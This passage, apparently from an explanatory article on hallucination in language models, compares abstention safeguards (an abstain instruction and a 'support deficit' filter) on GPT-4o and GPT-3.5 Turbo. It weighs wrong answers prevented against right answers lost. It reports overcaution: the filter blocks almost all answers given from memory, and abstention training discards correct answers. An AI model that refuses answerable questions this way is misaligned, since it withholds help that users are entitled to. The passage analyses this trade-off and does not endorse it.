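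### What abstaining costs

Developers can also add abstention from outside the model. Hintsanen combined an instruction to abstain with an automatic filter. For each answer, the filter calculates

support deficit = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

where *A* is how far three attempts at the question agree, *P* is how much the answer overlaps with the answer to a rephrased question, and *C* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. It blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55. The combined system abstains if either the model declines or the filter blocks the answer.

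These are the hallucination rates on the 50 questions, 40 of which the models should have declined:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30% | 50% |
| Filter only | 18% | 24% |
| Instruction only | 0% | 6% |
| Both | 0% | 4% |

The filter added nothing to the instruction for GPT-4o, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it prevented one more false answer.

The filter made more difference in a second test, which asked 100 questions without any supporting text. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 38 despite the instruction, and the filter blocked every answer. But this test counted all answers as hallucinations, even true ones. With no text, *C* is always zero, so if a model gives the same answer three times and *P* is 0.3, the deficit is 1 − 1.3/3, or 0.57, and the filter blocks the answer. It blocked 99 of GPT-4o's 100 answers, presumably including many true ones, so it would be of little use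 for questions a model has to answer from memory.

The combined system also declined one of the ten questions that GPT-4o could have answered. That loss is small in a test where four-fifths of the questions had no proper answer, but it could be larger for most real users, who ask a different mix. Suppose that 90 out of 100 questions are answerable. Declining a tenth of those would lose 9 right answers. Without any safeguard, GPT-4o gave unsupported answers to 15 of the 40 questions it should have declined, so it would give about 4 unsupported answers to the other 10 questions. The system would then lose more than two right answers for every false one it prevented. One refusal out of ten is too few to give a reliable rate, but whether the system prevents more false answers than it loses right ones clearly depends on the mix of questions.

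Kalai's penalty gives a way to decide whether such a trade is worthwhile. Abstaining more improves the score if

penalty × wrong answers avoided > right answers lost

When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B to check its answers, it gave 12.3 fewer wrong answers per hundred trivia questions and 2.7 fewer right ones. This is a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one. Training the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong avoided another 2.8 wrong answers but lost another 10 right ones. That is better than the trained check only if the penalty is more than 3.6 times the credit, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.78. That much caution might suit a nurse looking up a drug dose, but probably not someone stuck on a crossword.
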